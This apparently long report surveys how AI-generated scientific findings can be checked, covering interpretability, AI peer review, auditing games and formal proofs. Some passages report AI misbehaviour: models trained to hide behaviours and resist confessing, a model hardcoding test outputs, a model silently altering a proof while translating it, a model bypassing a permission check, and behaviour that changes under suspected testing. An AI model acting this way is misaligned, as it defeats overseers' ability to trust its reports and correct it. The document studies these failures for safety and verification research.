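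The team's own system, SKEPTHICAL, did best on the astrophysics papers, catching 70.6% of the errors. It combines several models with separate checks for each type of error, but GPT-5.5 with a shorter set of instructions caught 68.9%, so the extra models and checks may add little overall. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 with the detailed instructions did best, catching 81.1%.

Three judge models decided which errors each review had caught, and all three agreed 93.5% of the time. Because models often make the same mistakes, this agreement is only moderate evidence that the judges were right. A person checked their decisions for only one paper.

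Zubeldia and colleagues also ran the reviewers on clean copies to count false alarms. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections were clearly false. Objections to mathematics were judged false much more often, 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. A reviewer's objection should therefore be checked before it leads to a rejection.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 caught 71 of them for about 30 cents per paper, the weakest system caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, with the best system catching 71.6% of errors and six models combined catching 83.3%.

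Combining reviewers helped much more than voting did in Kohli's study, because a combined list counts an error as caught if even one reviewer finds it, while a majority vote discards an objection that only one reviewer raises. The reviewers still tended to miss the same errors. If the eleven systems that Litvak ranked had missed errors independently, they would almost certainly have caught all 100 between them.

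The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the preregistration details and the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged their absence. This is a serious weakness for reviewing agents, because an unreported failed attempt is also an omission. A reviewer given only the report will probably miss it, so the team should give the reviewer the full log and tell it to count the attempts.

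Combining reviewers also leaves people with many comments to read. The eleven systems made about 3,600 on the ten papers, including duplicates, and Litvak didn't measure how many were correct.

A team could use the same method for interpretability findings. It could swap the labels of two features, cut an analysis to 20 examples without changing the report, or write false explanations of models from a ground-truth testbed. It would mix these with ordinary findings and some known to be true, without telling the reviewers. Suppose two reviewers each pass 10 of 100 planted false findings, and six of those are passed by both. The pair's false acceptance rate is then about 6%, compared with the 1% expected if their errors were independent. The team measures this joint rate directly, so it doesn't have to assume anything about how the errors correlate.

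The estimate is still rough, because with 10 passes out of 100, a reviewer's true rate could be from about 5% to 18%. Planted errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones, as those in Litvak's first set were. If an agent writes deliberately misleading reports, its errors may be much harder to catch than any the team planted.

### Choosing reviewers and using their disagreements

Choosing reviewers from different developers sometimes reduces shared errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to judge product data, and found an error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. But Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference on their main dataset, where the correlation was 0.40 between Gemini models and 0.42 between frontier models from different developers. Using models from different developers is a sensible default, but the team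 should test the particular pair of models on planted errors.

In that study, weaker models' errors correlated far less with those of the frontier models, at only 0.07. This is partly because the weaker models were wrong about a third of the time, often on items that the frontier models got right. Even if a weak judge had repeated every mistake of a frontier judge, the correlation couldn't have been much above 0.5. The averages imply that a weak judge was wrong on roughly 43% of the items that a frontier judge got wrong. It would therefore catch more than half of the frontier judge's mistakes, but it would also dispute about a third of the frontier judge's correct verdicts.

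Adding weak models to a vote has mixed results. On Hossain and colleagues' main dataset, a mixed panel of eleven was right 91.5% of the time, less often than three frontier judges from different developers (93.3%). On a safety dataset, the mixed panel did better, 71.3% to 68.0%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Kohli tried more sophisticated ways of weighting the votes, but they closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters. It is usually better to rely on the strongest reviewer and use the others to raise objections that someone can check.

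Tools help if the reviewing model has to use them. In Zubeldia and colleagues' study, Claude Code with only the short prompt read the paper and replied without running any code. It caught 28.8% of astrophysics errors, compared with 36.7% for a single call to the same model. With detailed instructions, it wrote and ran 21 scripts and caught 61.0%, but it never retrieved a cited paper, although it could have. SKEPTHICAL, which has to retrieve cited papers, caught 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, compared with 26.7% for Claude Code. This advantage disappeared on the machine-learning papers, perhaps because the models' training had already covered that literature.

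The astrophysics result is the better guide because a reviewer can't already know a new finding about a model's internals. A reviewer that is free to skip the ablation may well skip it, as Claude Code often did when explaining circuits for Khan and colleagues. Requiring the experiment also makes shared misconceptions less harmful. Two reviewers may both expect a head to copy names, but ablating it gives a number that doesn't depend on their expectations, although they could still misread it.

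People can then review the findings on which the models disagree. In the example with 1,000 findings, independent reviewers would send people 180 disagreements, while reviewers with a correlation of 0.56 would send only 79. The correlated reviewers leave people less to review but let more errors through. Even if people settle every disagreement correctly, 36 false findings remain among those that both correlated reviewers passed, compared with 6 for independent reviewers.

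People should therefore also check a random sample of the findings that every reviewer passed. In a sample of 200, they would find about 19 wrong ones if the correlation between reviewers were 0.56, and about four if the reviewers were independent.

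## Usefulness in a practical task

A team can also accept a finding if it helps someone do a real task better than they could with the best method that doesn't use it. The task must matter outside interpretability, as catching harmful requests and predicting what a model will do both do. This standard measures whether a finding helps, whereas people who check a sample of accepted findings still have to decide whether each one is true.

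In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that the field should judge its work by its practical usefulness. They call work actionable if it leads people to decisions they wouldn't otherwise have made, and they rate it by how precisely it specifies an action and how well that action has been tested. Their main criticism is that researchers often compare interpretability methods only with each other, rather than with the real alternatives, prompting and fine-tuning.

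### A fair comparison

Suppose a company wants a chatbot to answer English questions in Portuguese, and steering with the agent's Portuguese feature works 17 times out of 20. Steering looks very useful compared with doing nothing, but adding "Answer in Portuguese" to the prompt would probably work nearly every time. The finding may still be true, but it fails this test.

To run the test properly, a team chooses the task and how to score it before anyone sees the finding. It then randomly assigns people or agents of similar skill to two groups, with equal time and compute. Both groups get the usual tools, including the strongest known method for the task, but only one gets the finding. A third group could get a plausible but false finding. If that group does as well as the group with the real finding, the content of the finding wasn't what helped.

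Small tests often miss modest benefits. If a finding raises the success rate from 60% to 70%, a test with 50 attempts per group has a standard error of about 9.5 percentage points, nearly as large as the benefit. Detecting the benefit 80% of the time takes about 350 attempts per group. Giving both groups the same problems usually reduces the number of attempts needed.

### CHIVE

In *Would this change your answer?*, a large study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools that read a model's activations help an agent predict how the model will behave. They needed thousands of behaviours with known causes, so they built a pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to find them.

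In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a script with a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. Given 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma claimed in 26 of 30 responses that it returns 2 to 9. When an agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, Gemma made this mistake in only 1 of 30 responses. The misleading names were clearly a cause, and finding this did not require examining the model's internals.

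CHIVE finds such cases in four steps:

1. **Sample:** The model answers each of 4,714 prompts 30 times. Most prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. **Screen:** Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt. It writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour, which then stays fixed.
3. **Investigate:** An Opus agent proposes causes and tests them in roughly 10 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 counts how many show the behaviour.
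4. **Verify:** A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and low-scoring investigations drop out.

Karvonen and colleagues used only the measured effects of the edits, because many of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item claims that a particular edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out anything in between. The false claims are hard to spot because the investigating agent had thought each of those edits worth trying. After removing vague, confounded and unreproducible cases, they had 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B.

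A predictor agent then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. The baseline predictor had only the conversation. The others could also call one of three tools up to five times: an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations; a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation in words; or an SAE with labelled features. The table shows the results for Gemma as AUROC, the chance that a predictor rates a true claim above a false one.

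| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. The tools didn't help with Qwen3-8B either. Allowing more calls made no difference, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings overnight.

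The tools did change the predictors' answers. In one case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The NLA's descriptions gave no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from those that don't, and the predictor correctly predicted that reminding Gemma what a chatbot does wouldn't help. In another case, Gemma had entered "xqc" as a Twitch channel because it was the default value of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would have no effect. The baseline predictor got this right because it noticed that "xqc" appeared nowhere else.

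Overall, the NLA made Opus more likely to expect no effect. Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. An average effect of zero can therefore include some findings that help and others that harm. CHIVE rates tools rather than individual findings, so a team that wants to accept a particular finding would have to give it to predictors and score how well they predict the behaviour it describes.

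The predictors also couldn't steer or patch the model, because that would have been nearly the same as running the experiment whose outcome they had to predict. The result therefore isn't evidence against findings that rest on causal interventions.

### Finding hidden behaviours

The same kinds of tools had looked better in auditing games. In these, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and auditors try to find out what it is. In a 2025 game, three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. But human teams are scarce, and a team can't replay a game once it knows the answer.

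Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used an agent as the auditor so that they could repeat the game many times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They taught the behaviour using either documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it, and used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the models not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if at least one was correct.

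With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without reading any activations. It had a second language model write many openings for the target model to continue as plain text. The agent could generate up to 25,000 tokens in every condition, but the second model's output didn't count towards this limit, so some of the gain may come from extra compute.

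Tools that read or changed activations helped mainly with the easiest group, the models that had learned from documents and had weaker training against confessing, where they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

Whether a tool appears to help can depend on the baseline. In the easiest group, the agent identified a bias against AI regulation in eight of 16 runs with an SAE. It succeeded in one run using only chat and in 15 using the best tool that didn't read activations.

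An agent may also fail to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected outputs. The SAE showed features for the input formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A finding can therefore fail a usefulness test because its user doesn't know what to do with it. Sheshadri and colleagues found this failure repeatedly and named it the tool-to-agent gap.

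Later work has made success in these games less convincing. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. How easily the tools revealed a quirk still depended strongly on the training method, the quirk and the original model. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers worked them into a model's normal training, which is probably closer to how unwanted behaviour arises in practice.

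The tools may have done better in auditing games than on CHIVE because narrow training can leave traces in a model's activations, so an auditor only has to look for something out of place. In CHIVE, the cause is usually part of the prompt, and the difficulty is working out which part matters. Karvonen and colleagues checked 479 true claims and found only 3 for which the NLA's output stated outright that the edited feature caused the behaviour.

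### Sparse autoencoders against simple methods

SAEs have been compared with ordinary methods most often. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used them to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. The baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations. They trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets, with different jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals). They had expected the SAE to do better on these unfamiliar examples, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

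The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC above 0.999. A classifier using about 20 SAE features fitted the training data but did distinctly worse on new examples. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The SAE was useful for checking the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues corrected this and similar flaws before the comparison. The corrections presumably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison may understate the SAE's value. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that simpler methods gave similar results when used to find accidental patterns and poor-quality data, and that adding SAEs to a combination of ordinary classifiers gave no consistent improvement.

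Smith and colleagues' team at Google DeepMind stopped giving priority to basic SAE research, although it kept SAEs as a tool. By December 2025, the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a further move from ambitious reverse-engineering to specific safety problems, with progress measured on proxy tasks that stand in for those problems. The team recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only when those fail.

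More recent evidence on SAEs is mixed. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, even though they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data.

SAE performance has partly recovered in steering. *AxBench* (2025) compares methods for making a model include a chosen concept in its answers. Its baselines include prompting and fine-tuning, which often beat the interpretability methods. Tan and colleagues compared answers steered with agent-chosen features only with unsteered answers and answers steered along random directions, so their scores can't show whether those features work better than prompting or fine-tuning.

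*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports that SAEs came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, once a supervised procedure had chosen and labelled the features. The earlier poor results therefore came at least partly from how people had chosen features, a task that an interpretability agent also performs. But coming close to LoRA doesn't show that SAEs beat the best alternative, and a fair comparison has to account for the labelled data used to choose the features.

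### Why a task is hard to fool

An agent can write a persuasive account of a circuit that doesn't work, as one did for the IOI circuit that scored -4.2%. The best argument for judging findings by their usefulness is that persuasive writing can't improve a practical result, such as how many harmful requests a filter catches. This argument matters more as agents write more of the reports. Orgad and colleagues argue that a successful application is also evidence that the finding reflects the model rather than a quirk of the analysis.

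Comparison with a strong baseline also shows when a finding only repeats what people could already see. In CHIVE, a judge model found support in the NLA's output for the claimed cause in 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Adding this evidence to the baseline's predictions improved AUROC by only 0.001.

Karvonen and colleagues applied the same reasoning to four published cases in which researchers had used an NLA to suggest why a model behaved oddly. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause. In every case, both models named the published cause among their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Even if the NLA explanations were all correct, someone could have got most of them by describing the behaviour to a chatbot.

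### Useful but wrong, true but useless

A wrong explanation can pass a usefulness test. A language filter built on a feature labeled as detecting Portuguese would catch most Portuguese news articles even if the feature responds to accented letters instead.

Whether an explanation helps also depends on who uses it. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour and gave the explanations to other models that had to predict that behaviour. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confidently worded and often wrong. A team that tested them only on a weak predictor would have accepted them.

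A method can work well even when nobody has a full explanation. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied a web agent that often tried to use buttons and search boxes that weren't on the page. Steering corrected 85% of these mistakes and broke 7% of valid actions. At those rates, it would fix about 570 of the 2,071 recorded actions and break about 100. But much of the effect disappeared after a small change in how the prompt listed the available actions. Changing the attention heads and MLP layers that seemed responsible fixed at most 8.9% of the mistakes.

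Even the practical benefit is uncertain, despite the 85% result. Aghzal and colleagues counted an action as a mistake if it wasn't on the list given to the agent. A short program could check each action against the list and prompt the agent to try again, so steering would have to work better than that program to be useful here.

A strict usefulness test would reject true findings that nobody has a use for yet. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge this and don't expect every study to produce an immediate application. Two of the findings they cite would have failed such a test when they were new. The idea that MLP layers work like a key-value memory came with no specific application but later led to methods for editing what a model knows. They also credit the discovery of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, with influencing the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer.

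Some critics worry more about how the test affects research. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a LessWrong post that broadly supports Google DeepMind's new approach, warns that the more researchers optimise a proxy task, the further it may drift from the real aim. An agent that can run the task thousands of times will probably cause this drift sooner than people would. Using a fresh task for the final test would help, as fresh prompts do, because the agent would not have optimised for it.

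### When nobody can check the answer

The hardest problem is that interpretability is most valuable when researchers don't know the answer, but they need the answer to score a task. Anyone who can query the model could answer CHIVE's questions without interpretability tools, by making the edit and checking the result. In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum post about CHIVE, co-author Samuel Marks called CHIVE a fair test that lowered his opinion of the tools, though he had never expected them to be most useful for this kind of task.

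Marks's example of a better use is detecting that a model refrained from seriously harming someone because it suspected a test. Researchers could make the scenario more realistic and see whether the model behaves worse, but it is very hard to build a convincing scenario in which a model could kill someone. Reading the suspicion from the model's activations might be the only practical option, and there would then be no task score to confirm the reading.

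This is a good reason not to dismiss the tools, but it isn't evidence that they work in such cases. Anthropic uses similar tools in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. A card might state that a model saw its bypass of a permission check as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have bypassed the check without that belief. They recommend treating such causal claims as suggestive, testing them by intervention where possible, and reporting separately what a reader could have learned from the transcript alone.

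Usefulness is therefore a good standard for claims about what people can do with a finding, such as "this probe catches harmful requests that our current filter misses". For a claim about mechanism, success on a task is at most supporting evidence, and failure is only weak evidence against it.

The test is weakest for claims that something is absent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. Suppose also that an audit would find the behaviour 58% of the time, the success rate of the best tool on AuditBench, and would never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4.5%. On the hardest group of AuditBench models, the average success rate was 22.2%, and at that rate the chance would still be about 8%. A team auditing a new model doesn't know which of these rates applies, or whether the true rate is lower than both.

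## How other sciences accept machine-generated discoveries

Other sciences already produce results faster than people can check them. Programs predict protein structures, propose crystals and write mathematical proofs, and cheap DNA chips let geneticists test hundreds of thousands of variants at once. Each field has had to decide which results to believe, and their answers differ mostly because they can measure different things.

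### Proteins and a blind contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and working out that shape by experiment can take months or years. Since 1994, a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested computer predictions every two years. The organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose shapes they have worked out, or soon will, but haven't published. Entrants get only the sequence of amino acids and must submit a predicted shape by a deadline. Independent assessors, who don't know which group sent which prediction, then compare each one with the shape found by experiment.

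The best-known score, GDT, averages four percentages:

$$\text{GDT}=\frac{P_1+P_2+P_4+P_8}{4}$$

where $P_d$ is the percentage of amino acids that lie within $d$ ångströms of their true position. (Neighbouring carbon atoms in a protein are about 1.5 ångströms apart.) A prediction with 60%, 80%, 95% and 100% at the four distances would score about 84. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4, and the organisers regard about 90 as comparable to an experiment. DeepMind hadn't chosen the targets and couldn't have looked up the answers, so biologists accepted the result very quickly. The contest also exposes weaknesses. In 2022 it added RNA molecules, and the deep-learning entries lost to groups that relied on older methods and expert judgement.

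CASP has about a hundred targets per round, while DeepMind's public database holds over 200 million predictions. To help users decide which predictions to trust, AlphaFold gives every amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how well the predicted structure around it would match an experiment. Scores above 90 mean very high confidence, and users shouldn't interpret regions below 50 as a structure. A separate score estimates the error in the position of one part relative to another, because a program can get both halves of a protein right and still put them at the wrong angle.

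AlphaFold's predictions can be wrong even where its confidence is high. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions with 102 maps of electron density, which crystallographers compute from X-ray measurements. The published experimental structures correlated with these maps at 0.86 on average, and AlphaFold's predictions at 0.56. Many predictions fitted very well, but some parts with very high confidence did not. AlphaFold 2 also doesn't account for the drugs, metal ions and other molecules that bind to a protein and can change its shape. A biologist who needs the exact shape of a binding site therefore still has to do the experiment.

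### Crystals that may not be new

Materials scientists had no such contest when two large claims appeared in November 2023. GNoME, another Google DeepMind system, proposes crystals and accepts them on the basis of a calculation. It compares a crystal's energy with that of the best mixture of competing compounds made from the same atoms:

$$\Delta E = E_{\text{crystal}} - E_{\text{best mixture}}$$

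If $\Delta E$ is zero or negative, the crystal should not break down into the others. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reported 2.2 million new structures, of which about 380,000 were the most stable. Other researchers had independently made 736 of the structures.

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, examined GNoME's stable structures and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. More than 18,000 of the structures contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium. Cheetham and Seshadri also objected to the word "materials", which they reserve for compounds with a demonstrated use. Google DeepMind stood by its claims. Both sides could be right, since GNoME's calculation tests only stability and the critics mostly questioned other properties.

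The second claim went further because it concerned real samples. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, mixes powders, heats them and identifies the product from its X-ray diffraction pattern. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Software compared each pattern with the one expected from the target's predicted structure and estimated how much of the sample was the target.

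*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) re-examined every product the A-Lab claimed and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. Some of the automatic fits to the diffraction data were poor. The A-Lab's analysis also overlooked disorder. The predicted crystals had each element in its own set of positions, but in a real crystal two similar metals often share positions at random. The A-Lab's product could therefore be a known disordered compound whose diffraction pattern was close enough to the predicted one for the software to accept it.

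Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, replied that a person could analyse the patterns better and that the project aimed to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve. This is a reasonable defence of the robotics, but not of the word "novel" in the title. The prediction and the analysis both assumed an ordered structure, so the analysis was poorly suited to testing that assumption. The acceptance rule took almost no effort to apply, but specialists later had to go through the patterns themselves.

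### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a proof assistant can remove most of the need for this kind of expert judgement. The user writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean. A small program then checks that every step follows from the axioms or earlier results, so a reader doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

Such proofs used to take people years to write, but AI can now write them much faster. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that agents at Anthropic formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September 2026, producing about 13 million lines of code, and that by November the company could do it in 30 hours. Formalisation also catches mistakes that human referees missed. While formalising the classification of finite simple groups, a proof tens of thousands of pages long, the startup Axiom Math reportedly found 96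 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers.

Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Suppose someone wants to prove a theorem about even numbers and mistakenly writes the condition "n is even and n is odd". No number meets this condition, so Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. People have to catch this by reading the statement and the definitions it uses, which is much less work than reading the proof but still takes expertise.

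A Lean check can pass even when the written proof it is meant to verify is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of a true theorem, that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x\ge-1$. The proof factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is $-1$ at $x=0$, where the real value is 1. When asked to translate this argument into Lean, the model used the correct factors without saying so and returned a valid proof.

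Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The proof, released in September 2026, is meant to settle one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. One lemma in the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and so proves something weaker. Another bound differs in its form and its proof. These mismatches don't show that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that it is. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs.

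They also prove that no algorithm can faithfully translate every mathematical text. This is a worst-case result, so a person can still compare a particular lemma with its Lean version, as they did.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 unreviewed mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, as announced in its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The manuscripts, posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code, are grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* adds that OpenAI had posed the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

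Only some of the 700 AI-generated mathematical works OpenAI published came with Lean proofs. Quanta Magazine reports about a third, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives the repository's own figure of about 42% of the main results. The two sources may be counting different things, or OpenAI may have added proofs between the two reports. OpenAI warned that the rest might contain errors.

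The first errors came out within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two depended on. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the errors, while Infobae credits outside experts.

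The low withdrawal rate, three out of 722, is weak evidence of how many errors remain, because few people have read the manuscripts closely. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who works on formal proofs, looked at 30 in his own area and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have binned it.

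Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he told Scientific American that OpenAI should also publish the problems its model failed to solve. Those failures matter less when a proof has been checked in Lean, because if Lean accepts a proof of the right statement, the theorem is true however many attempts the model made. The only evidence for an unformalised proof is that it has persuaded a reader, and 4,000 attempts give a model many chances to produce a proof that is persuasive but wrong. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

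A proof check doesn't test novelty either. Scientific American reported that two of the most exciting results in an earlier set from Astra used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. By the end of October, OpenAI had become more cautious about at least one claim. It announced that its model had proved part of another Millennium problem, on Yang–Mills theory, but kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Mathematicians objected to this too, Hindustan Times reports, because nobody outside the committee can check the claim.

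### Genetics after the candidate genes

Geneticists needed a rule for accepting noisy evidence, which no computer can check line by line. In the 1990s they usually picked a gene that seemed relevant to a disease, compared a few hundred patients with healthy people, and reported an association if it was significant at the 5% level. *A comprehensive review of genetic association studies* (Hirschhorn, Lohmueller and colleagues, 2002) found that of 166 associations studied at least three times, only six had replicated consistently.

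Chips that measure hundreds of thousands of variants at once could have made this much worse. The human genome has roughly a million independent common variants, so testing all of them at the 5% level would give about 50,000 false associations. Geneticists therefore agreed on a stricter threshold for everyone:

$$\frac{0.05}{1{,}000{,}000}=5\times10^{-8}$$

Journals also came to expect replication in a separate group of people, with the same variant, the same trait and the same direction of effect. The threshold doesn't depend on how many tests a team ran, so a team gains nothing by hiding some of them.

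The new rule discredited much earlier work. *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses for Major Depression* (Border, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) tested 18 popular candidate genes for depression in samples of up to 443,264 people. As a group, these genes were no more associated with depression than non-candidate genes.

The threshold's main drawback was that it rejected true effects. By 2010, the variants that had passed it explained about 5% of the variation in people's height. *Common SNPs explain a large proportion of the heritability for human height* (Yang, Benyamin and colleagues, 2010) estimated that all common variants together explained about 45%. Most of the real effects were too small to pass the threshold in the samples of the time, so geneticists had to recruit far more people to find them.

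A strict threshold also doesn't protect against a faulty instrument. A 2010 paper in *Science* reported genetic signatures of very long life, but the researchers retracted it the next year because of errors in one of the genotyping chips and inadequate quality control. The associations were far too strong to be due to chance, but many were artefacts.

Passing the threshold doesn't reveal a mechanism. In 2007, geneticists found that variants inside a gene called FTO were strongly associated with obesity, and many researchers then studied what FTO does. *Obesity-associated variants within FTO form long-range functional connections with IRX3* (Smemo, Tena and colleagues, 2014) showed that the region containing those variants acts on a different gene, IRX3, about half a million DNA letters away.

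### What interpretability can borrow

Geneticists took seven years to connect the obesity variants in FTO to IRX3, but interpretability researchers can settle a question like that much faster. If an agent reports that a feature is associated with Portuguese, someone can ablate the feature the same afternoon, in the model the claim is about. Interpretability researchers therefore have less excuse for stopping at an association, however significant.

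The genome-wide threshold adapts well to searches through a fixed list. For the dictionary of 131,072 features in SAEScientist-Bench, the equivalent would be 0.05/131,072, or about $3.8\times10^{-7}$. By the usual approximation, a test at this level needs about 4.5 times as much data as one at the 5% level to keep an 80% chance of detecting a given effect. Geneticists had to recruit more volunteers to get the extra data, while an interpretability agent only needs to run more prompts. A finding that passes the threshold should still have to meet a minimum effect size.

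A circuit search has no comparable list. There are more than $10^{28}$ ways to choose 26 attention heads from the 144 in GPT-2 small, and an agent can also vary the prompts, the metric and the kind of ablation. No single threshold could cover all these choices, so new tests of a fixed claim are better protection.

A blind contest like CASP is probably the most useful thing to copy, but the answers would be harder to keep secret in interpretability. CASP entrants can't solve a protein's structure by experiment before the deadline, whereas anyone with a model's weights can run an ablation in minutes. The organisers would therefore have to collect the explanations before choosing the interventions. Someone who had read only an explanation would then predict the effects, and the organisers would run the interventions and publish every score. Because each test is so quick, a round could have thousands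 of targets instead of a hundred.

Such a contest would score something narrower than CASP does. CASP assessors compare the coordinates an entrant submits with measured ones, but an interpretability agent submits an explanation in words, and two different explanations may predict the results of the same interventions equally well. The equivalent of a solved structure exists only for models with built-in mechanisms, which are much simpler than the models people want to understand.

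The contest could also provide the data for confidence scores. An agent would give each finding a probability of passing the next test, and about nine in ten of the findings it rated at 90% should pass. However, AlphaFold learned its scores from a large archive of experimental structures. Interpretability researchers could build an archive of measured effects fairly quickly, so an agent could learn to score reliably whether an ablation will have the effect the report predicts. But no archive exists from which an agent could learn how often its account of the mechanism is right.

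Formal checking carries over least, because there is no formal language for claims such as "this feature represents Portuguese". Compact proofs are an exception, but they cover claims about a model's accuracy, and so far mostly in small models. The Navier–Stokes mismatch still shows why the accepted finding should be only the statement that was checked. For example, a program can check that a feature's activation is above 2 on 475 of 500 Portuguese passages and below 0.5 on 475 of 500 Spanish ones. If that passes, the finding should be recorded in those terms, with the broader label marked as an interpretation. Judging whether the label fits is harder than comparing a Lean theorem with a paper, because interpretability researchers have no agreed definition of "represents", while mathematicians agree on what a derivative is.

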